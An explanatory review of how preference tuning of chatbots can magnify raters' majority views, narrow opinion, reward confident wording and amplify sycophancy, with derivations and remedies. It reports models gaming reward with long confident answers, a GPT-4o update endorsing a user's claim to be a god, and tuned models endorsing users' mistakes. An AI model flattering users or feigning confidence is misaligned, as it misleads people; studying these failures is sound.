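# How preference tuning of chatbots may affect public opinion and expressed uncertainty

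## How preference tuning works and how it could reach public opinion

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to produce answers that people judge better. It shapes much of how chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write, including their warmth, tidy layout and readiness to commit to an answer. The judgements come from a relatively small pool of raters, while hundreds of millions of people use the models every week. Some researchers suspect that the raters' preferences could influence public opinion through the models. This might shift the average view, narrow the range of views, or make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

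### From text prediction to a chatbot

Training starts with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

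The first of those later stages, before the comparisons, is instruction tuning. Developers show the base model examples of questions with good answers until it learns the format. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose method became standard, needed only about 10,000 examples.

Suppose a rater compares a model's two answers to the question "Do school uniforms improve behaviour?" The first is "Yes. Uniforms improve behaviour because pupils stop competing over clothes." The second is "They may help a little, but the studies conflict, so it is hard to be sure." The rater picks the confident answer because it seems clearer and more useful. Some interfaces let raters choose among eight grades of preference, but training usually uses only which answer won, not by how much or why. The chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, since, as Lambert points out, it only has to be preferred to the other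 one.

Developers next train a reward model on tens of thousands of such comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 60 of 100 raters choose the confident answer about uniforms, the gap that fits best is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it generalises from features that the preferred answers tended to share. A thousand such comparisons could train it to give higher scores to firm wording or to support for uniforms. If the two always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects.

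The chatbot then trains against these scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong: Lambert describes models that drift into long, confident-sounding answers that score well and help nobody more than before. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The training objective becomes

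$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The divergence is the average, over the answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of new probability over old. An answer that has become twice as likely adds ln 2, or 0.69, each time it appears. A large $\beta$ keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

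Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, with both measured against the starting model. This saves a lot of engineering but does not remove the influence of the raters' tastes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that biased human feedback remains a problem whichever algorithm uses it.

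Training has become more elaborate since InstructGPT. Leading chatbots now go through many rounds of it, and other models supply a good share of the comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can check answers and reward only correct ones, so a wrong answer gets no reward however confident it sounds. No program can check whether a town should require school uniforms, so on contested questions like this, rewards still depend on the judgement of people, or of models standing in for them.

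### The chain from raters to the public

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue that chatbots which speak in one authoritative voice narrow the beliefs of the people who use them. Theirs is a narrative review and adds no new data, but it states the worry clearly. For preference tuning to be the cause, four things have to hold:

1. Raters, taken together, favour a certain tone, view or degree of confidence.
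2. Tuning turns that preference into a stronger tendency in the chatbot.
3. Users take over some of what the chatbot expresses.
4. The effects on separate users add up across the population instead of cancelling.

If raters were evenly divided between two kinds of answer, the reward model would score both equally and tuning would favor neither. But there is reason to doubt that raters are evenly divided. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a bias against uncertain language in the human comparisons it examined. The InstructGPT raters were also not representative of the public. Ghosh and colleagues cite figures showing that 89% were university-educated and 47% were aged between 25 and 34. Replacing raters with written principles may not help much. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model compared answers under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattering or agreeing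 with the user at the expense of accuracy). The reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

In theory, tuning turns a 60–40 preference into a much stronger tendency than 60–40, because the best policy under the objective above raises an answer's probability exponentially with its reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the danger with an imaginary survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other options. A chatbot that gave the leading answer 99% of the time would make this modest majority look nearly unanimous.

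Developers can counter this by raising $\beta$ or adding a penalty for the unwanted trait. When *From Constitutions to Control* penalised sycophancy, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Real training also has many aims, some of which may counteract this effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the same caution about their own experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, which train models only towards one side of a value dispute. They also distinguish a model's default stance, which it expresses when nobody asks for a perspective, from its steerability, which is its ability to adopt another perspective on request. A one-sided default does less harm if users can and do ask for the other side.

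A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether users absorb any of this, because they may check the answer, ignore it or know better. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that forecasters had absorbed the models' views on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro accounted for that, the remaining movement towards the models was indistinguishable from zero.

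That is weak evidence of a break in the chain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot, since as a crowd they were far more accurate than any of the three models tested.

The last link fails if one user's move to the left offsets another's to the right, if each effect fades before the next conversation, or if friends and newspapers bring people back to their earlier views. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with everybody, so it would do harm by hardening the views people already hold rather than by moving them in a common direction. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, made it so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce such behaviour when raters reward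 support and confidence over accuracy.

### Why a shared bias does not average out

People pick up mistaken ideas from many places, and in a large population many of these errors cancel out. The worry about chatbots depends on their influence not cancelling in this way, which could happen if a model pushes all its users in the same direction. Suppose each user's view moves by $b + e_i$, where $b$ is a push that every user of the model receives and $e_i$ is the effect of anything specific to user $i$, such as how they phrased the question. If the $e_i$ are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, their average is typically about 1 point from zero for a hundred users and 0.01 for a million. The push $b$ does not shrink as users are added, so a two-point bias is still two points across a million users. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis,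 Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which one model quietly nudges millions of users the same way.

The same problem turns up wherever many decisions lean on one system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave everyone worse off, because all of them now fail together. A simple formula gives the loss. If $N$ forecasters make errors with a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

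$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters, which can never exceed $1/\rho$ however large $N$ becomes.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies barely changed that.

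They also compared versions of Tülu 3 from just before and just after DPO. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. Accuracy rose too, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. These results come from bets between programs on two-option questions, and the correlation would carry over to people who consult the programs only to the extent that they adopt the answers.

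Switching to another company's chatbot may offer limited protection. On 568 forecasting questions, Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. It is unclear how much of this correlation comes from preference tuning, because the companies also train on much of the same text and use similar architectures. Across five topics, human errors on Metaculus already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed. This comparison is limited, but it suggests that people already shared some of the models' biases, in which case chatbots would have little room to move opinion further in that direction.

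### Shift, narrowing and certainty

The claim that chatbots influence opinion can mean three things: they change a group's average view (opinion shift), they reduce the spread of views, whether or not the average moves (homogenisation), or they change how sure people are. A study that finds one of these effects has not shown the other two.

The table starts with five hypothetical people whose support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. It compares the result of a chatbot moving each person a fifth of the way towards 60 with other things that could happen to them.

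| What happens | Resulting views | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
| Each moves a fifth of the way towards 60 | 20, 36, 52, 68, 84 | 52 | 22.6 |
| Each moves up 2 points | 12, 32, 52, 72, 92 | 52 | 28.3 |
| Each moves a fifth of the way towards 50 | 18, 34, 50, 66, 82 | 50 | 22.6 |
| Each moves a fifth further from 50 | 2, 26, 50, 74, 98 | 50 | 33.9 |

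With the pull towards 60, the mean rises by only 2 points while the spread falls by a fifth. The people at the edges move most, with the one at 10 rising ten points and the one at 90 falling six. Movements in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the mean, so a pollster who tracked only averages would report almost no change. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a rule of the same form for an AI system that rewrites people's posts. An opinion $x$ becomes $mx + (1-m)\nu$, where $\nu$ is the position the system treats as neutral. For the pull towards 60, $m$ is 0.8 and $\nu$ is 60. The last row is roughly what a sycophantic chatbot might produce if it encouraged everyone in the direction they already leaned.

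The size of a shift also depends on the unit. That rise from 50 to 52 is 2 scale points. Divided by the original standard deviation, it is 0.07 standard deviations, which looks negligible. But the share of people above the midpoint rises by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, because the one undecided person has crossed it. In experiments, some participants never use the chatbot that researchers assign to them. An intention-to-treat effect averages over everyone assigned a chatbot, so if half of them use it and move by 4 points while the rest don't change, the reported effect is 2 points.

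None of these figures measures certainty, so they would stay the same if all five people kept their views but went from 60% sure to 90% sure. Whether that is a mistake depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps. Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers may one day know how uniforms affect exam results, but whether schools ought to require them has no answer to check against, so on that question researchers can record only that people have become surer.

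Chatbots mostly express doubt in words, and those words can also fail to match the accuracy of their answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who used the wording to sort right answers from wrong ones would have done only slightly better than by tossing a coin.

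## Mathematical arguments that tuning magnifies majority preferences

The standard training objective magnifies the preferences of the majority of raters, although a chatbot could instead give each answer about as often as raters prefer it. Slocum and colleagues calculated the size of the magnification from the Bradley–Terry rule and the KL-penalised objective.

### From an 80–20 split to near-unanimity

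Take a question with two possible answers, $y$ and $y'$, and suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the scores that fit best satisfy

$$e^{r(y)-r(y')} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an 80–20 split the right-hand side is 4.

The next step is to find the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

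where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the candidate is the unique best policy. With two answers, $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p$, which turns the formula into

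$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent on the raters' preferences lies between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80–20 split becomes odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to 1, so the majority answer appears about 99.9999% of the time.

A 55–45 split corresponds to odds of 1.22 to 1. Raising these odds to the tenth power gives 7.4 to 1, so the majority answer appears 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, the minority answer would appear about once in 520 million answers. The table gives the majority answer's share for several splits, assuming the starting model gives both answers equally often.

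| Raters who prefer the answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The result also holds for more than two answers if a generalised Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters' choices. In the imaginary survey on income inequality, where the runner-up had 20%, the tuned model would give the 55% answer about 99.996% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

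The result also depends on the leaning that the starting model picked up from its training text. Suppose it gives the minority answer ten times as often as the majority one. Tuning on an 80–20 preference among raters easily reverses that, but tuning on a 55–45 preference raises the majority answer to only 43% of responses, so the minority answer remains more common.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already described this problem and called its extreme form preference collapse. They stressed that it persists even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Hiring more raters or fitting their choices more closely would not remove it, because the distortion comes from the training objective.

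### What sharpening does to calibration, and a remedy

The same exponent makes a model overconfident. If 80% of raters prefer a particular answer to each of a set of factual questions, and those answers are right 80% of the time, a model that matched the raters by giving those answers 80% probability would be calibrated. The tuned model gives them 99.9999%, so it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats lost variety as a kind of miscalibration, in which a model gives too much probability to the typical answer and too little to others that are just as valid.

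Slocum and colleagues tested the prediction on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They had it begin each reply to a multiple-choice question with a letter, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D. After DPO, the model was less well calibrated on both TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Users don't normally see these probabilities, and the wording of an answer may convey more or less confidence than the probabilities indicate.

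Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It splits into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how widely the model spreads its answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the model writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. Ordinary tuning weights both by $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a weight of its own, $\alpha$, and the best policy becomes

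$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary tuning. Setting $\alpha = 1$ uses the raters' share unchanged, so if the starting model is neutral, an 80–20 preference among raters produces an 80–20 split in the output.

Raising $\beta$ to 1 would also remove the exponent, but would restore the starting model's leanings at full strength. If that model is ten times as likely to give the minority answer as the majority one, $\beta = 1$ leaves the answer that 80% of raters prefer with a share of only 29%. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 76%, close to the raters' split.

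Slocum and colleagues got their best results between these settings, since quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning were better calibrated than DPO models and similarly accurate. They also wrote more varied stories, whereas the DPO model kept reusing the same doctor's name and family relationship. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts allowed, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% because its attempts used different methods. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely method usually works, so developers who care mostly about single answers have a reason to keep the sharpening.

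Xiao and colleagues had proposed a similar correction that rewards entropy and drops the pull towards the starting model. They applied it only to responses that resemble natural language. In tests on two small models, it cut the divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 in one and from 1.16 to 0.68 in the other. The method removed less than half of the mismatch in each case, although in theory it removes all of it.

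*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training objective but changes which answers it compares. It uses a good but unusual answer from a pool as the winner and a bad but common one as the loser. When asked for random character descriptions, models trained this way produced up to 45.6% more variety than models trained with DPO on their own fresh output.

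### Raters' taste for familiar text

The argument so far takes the raters' preferences as given and shows what training does to them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a source of narrowing in the preferences themselves. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like familiar things more, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater who chooses between two equally correct answers may therefore pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

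$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + a \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The base model's probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ stands in for familiarity, because the model learned it from an enormous amount of ordinary text. The weight $a$ is positive if raters favour the familiar. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 + a/\beta}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

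Among answers of equal true quality, the second factor is constant and the first raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. This makes common answers more common and nearly eliminates rare ones. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly would also reproduce their preference for familiar answers.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, as measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 times as high. With a second base model, the ratio was 1.47. At $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1.42 becomes a factor of about 33, which multiplies the advantage the more typical answer already had in the base model.

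The fitted weight on familiarity, 0.57 for Llama, must be divided by the number of word fragments in the answer before it goes into the exponent $1 + a/\beta$, because the fit used the average log-probability per fragment and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 fragments, this gives an exponent of only about 1.06, compared with 6.7 without the correction. The factor of 33 is unaffected because it comes directly from the gap in reward.

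Even among equally correct answers, typical ones may be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer them. The study also measured how familiar the text was, rather than the opinions in it. That this preference narrows the range of views is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since people often express conventional views in conventional words.

Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a chatbot that told the same joke each of the five times it was asked for one about coffee, but gave five different jokes when asked once for five with their probabilities. Across creative writing tasks, the paper reports that this kind of request increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But someone who asks an ordinary question gets a single answer, which will tend to be the typical one.

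### When tuning increases agreement with the user

Raters may also favour whichever answer agrees with the person asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes a tuned model more likely to endorse a user's mistake. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it. With $\beta$ as above (their paper uses its inverse), tuning changes the probability of agreement by

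$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the change in agreement has the same sign as the covariance. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones.

Suppose the starting model endorses a certain mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model endorses it 76% of the time. If the starting model endorsed it only 1% of the time, tuning would raise that to 7%. Tuning therefore adds far fewer percentage points when the starting model almost never makes the mistake.

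When tuning is very light, the condition depends only on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement can have the lower average even when it wins most comparisons. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. Its average reward is still slightly below that of correction, because a 1% win rate implies a very low score. Very light tuning would therefore reduce agreement a little, while tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would increase it sharply, since the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the agreeing answers that score well.

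Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other prompts, this selection made agreement rarer. Although the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, a model that had gone through full RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more than its predecessor did.

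The theory also yields a correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the 30% example, that amount is 0.2, the reward gap implied by a 55–45 preference, and subtracting it returns agreement to exactly 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to prevent any increase in agreement, this one changes the tuned model the least. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can side with the user just by leaving things out.

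### A shared view or an echo

A preference for sycophantic answers and an equally strong preference for one fixed view can have opposite effects on the public. Suppose one user supports school uniforms, another opposes them, and both make their views known. The table shows how often each would get an answer in favour of uniforms at $\beta = 0.1$, if the starting model is neutral and each preference adds 0.2 to the reward.

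| What raters favour | Supporter | Opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers in favour of uniforms | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Answers that agree with the user | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Both of these | 98% | 50% | 74% |

If a chatbot expresses the same view to a supporter and an opponent of that view, and both adopt some of what they read, the opponent moves towards the supporter. If the chatbot instead agrees with each user, their views stay apart or harden. Anyone who tested the agreeing chatbot without stating a view would find it balanced.

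In the last row, the supporter gets near-constant confirmation while the opponent gets an even mixture of confirmation and challenge. Opinion could drift towards uniforms because supporters are challenged less, even if the chatbot never argues hard against anyone.

Whether tuning makes a model agree with each user or express one fixed view may depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters might reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. They conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as happens when users rate their own chats. Separate raters who prefer their own beliefs would reward answers that match those beliefs rather than the user's. If most of these raters held the same belief, tuning would favour it for every user.

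### How far the arguments apply to real chatbots

The algebra concerns preferences between answers, not opinions. Raters could split 80–20 over school uniforms and still mostly prefer an answer that sets out both sides. Tuning would then magnify that preference, and nearly all users would get the balanced answer. Whether this magnification narrows the range of views users see depends on which answers raters prefer in practice, which can't be derived mathematically.

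The formulas also describe the end point of an idealised process, with unlimited comparisons and a perfect search for the best policy. Real training stops earlier, so the 99.9999% figure is better read as showing the direction of the effect than as a forecast. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early cannot remove the bias entirely, because the target itself is biased. Developers also tune models more than once. If they ran a second round on similar comparisons and measured the KL penalty from the newly tuned model, the exponents would add, and a 55–45 preference would go from 88% after one full round to 98% after two.

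Answers can also start to narrow well before training reaches its optimum. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analysed how probabilities change during training on reward alone. Suppose a model gives two good answers 50% and 30% of the time and a bad one 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each good answer beats it by 0.2. Training multiplies that advantage by the answer's current probability, which gives the more common answer a push of 0.10 and the rarer one a push of 0.06. The more common answer therefore pulls ahead, even though both are equally good. The KL penalty resists this, but developers have to tune it carefully. In a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region. Moving around a grid is very different from expressing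 opinions, though, and the push disappears if every answer earns the same reward.

Mixing objectives can weaken the magnification. If developers average the raters' reward with one that scores both answers on uniforms equally, the gap between the answers halves, and the 55–45 preference yields 73% instead of 88%. Adding an objective that favoured the minority's answer could cancel the magnification. Halving every reward score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the exponent can't be calculated from a developer's published $\beta$ alone.

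*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out with answers that vary more than the human text they are supposed to match. Training on example answers, without preference comparisons, could bring variety closer to that of the human text, whether it began too high or too low. The paper still acknowledges that preference tuning tends to reduce variety and that collecting more comparisons does not fix this.

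Some of the disagreement that tuning removes is just error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, and researchers think much of this was random error. If 80% of raters recognise the right answer to a factual question and the rest choose wrongly, a chatbot that copied their split would be wrong a fifth of the time. Sharpening works like a majority vote, so it would make the chatbot right almost always. But if raters split the same way over school uniforms, sharpening would remove nearly all trace of a view that a fifth of them sincerely held. A record of which answer won doesn't show whether the raters in the minority made a mistake or held a different opinion.

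## Tests of whether preference tuning rewards confident wording

The sharpening described above would magnify any preference raters have for confident wording. Researchers have looked for this preference in raters' choices, reward model scores and the resulting chatbots. Raters are slightly biased against hedged answers, and most of the reward models tested are heavily biased against them. The effect on chatbots varies with the training data.

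### Raters' choices

*Relying on the Unreliable*, an early study, counted expressions of doubt ("I think it's") and certainty ("I'm certain it's") in four sets of comparisons used to train a public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). Raters therefore favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones, and users tend to read plain statements as confident.

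The effect is small. If no comparison had hedges on both sides, a hedged text beat an unhedged one about 47% of the time. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a model tuned to the theoretical optimum would have odds of about 3 to 1 against hedging an otherwise identical answer. The answers that raters compared also differed in other ways, so part of the gap may exist because weaker answers contain more hedges.

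Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven sets of comparisons between chatbot answers in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, which left mostly advice and opinion. These matter more for public opinion than trivia does. They then trained a small neural network to find features that often differ between two answers, and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

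| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
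| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

The PRISM raters, who were told to start conversations about values, disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give one. They liked a neutral tone (+9) and, when they asked about abortion, concrete information about it (+11). A chatbot tuned on their choices might sound sure of its facts while staying even-handed on politics. This weakens the case that a taste for confidence pushes users towards one political view, but such a chatbot could still make users too sure of the facts behind their views. The figures are correlations, and the HH-RLHF feature mixes honest doubt with evasion, so raters may have disliked the evasion more than the doubt.

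### Reward models' scores

Researchers can use a reward model to score two versions of an answer that differ only in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* ran a rough version of this test with OpenAssistant's public reward model, using only the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a line stating a confidence level out of 10 to complete answers from RewardBench, a test made up of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They used nearly 3,000 pairs, with high confidence levels of 7 to 10 and low ones of 0 to 3. When two copies of the same good answer differed only in this number, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 97% of the time. For bad answers it did so 87% of the time, although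 a confident mistake is worse than a tentative one.

They then gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one. ArmoRM rated the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when there were no confidence scores. They also tested a version of Tülu 2 trained with DPO, which can act as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Its error rate rose less, from 25% to 36%. Ordinary preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so these tests show how reward models generalize to unfamiliar text. They don't directly measure the effect of everyday phrases such as "I'm not sure".

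Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested such phrases on five public reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The questions came from four benchmarks: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). To add doubt, they began the answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added doubt, a reward model that can do the task should give rewards in this order:

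$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

A reward model should score a correct answer slightly lower when it is hedged, because the user gains nothing from the hedge, and a wrong answer higher, because the hedge warns the user. But averaged over the benchmarks, all five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. On individual benchmarks, the only exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where the hedged version scored higher 63% of the time.

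The table gives averages over the four benchmarks before and after Fein and colleagues repaired each model. The last column shows how much less often the right answer outscored a direct wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer outscores direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
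| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

The average loss before the repair was 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, a hedged right answer lost to a direct wrong one more often than it won, so a chatbot in training would earn more reward for the direct wrong answer.

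Reward models usually marked down doubt even when they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct right answer above the hedged one on 98.6% of the MMLU questions where it could not make that distinction, compared with 99.7% of those where it could. Marking down doubt could be justified if a model did so only when it recognised the answer as correct.

### Removing the "uncertainty direction"

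A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues collected the lists for several hundred hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that captures how hedging changes the model's internal state. They then removed this component from the list $h$ for every new answer:

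$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the list had only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and hedging affected only the first, the result would be $(0, 4)$, and the score could no longer depend on the first number.

As the table shows, this removed nearly all the loss of accuracy. The remaining preference for directness also made more sense. On MMLU, the repaired Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it could tell right answers from wrong ones, and 34% of the time when it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers many other tasks, stayed at 70.1%.

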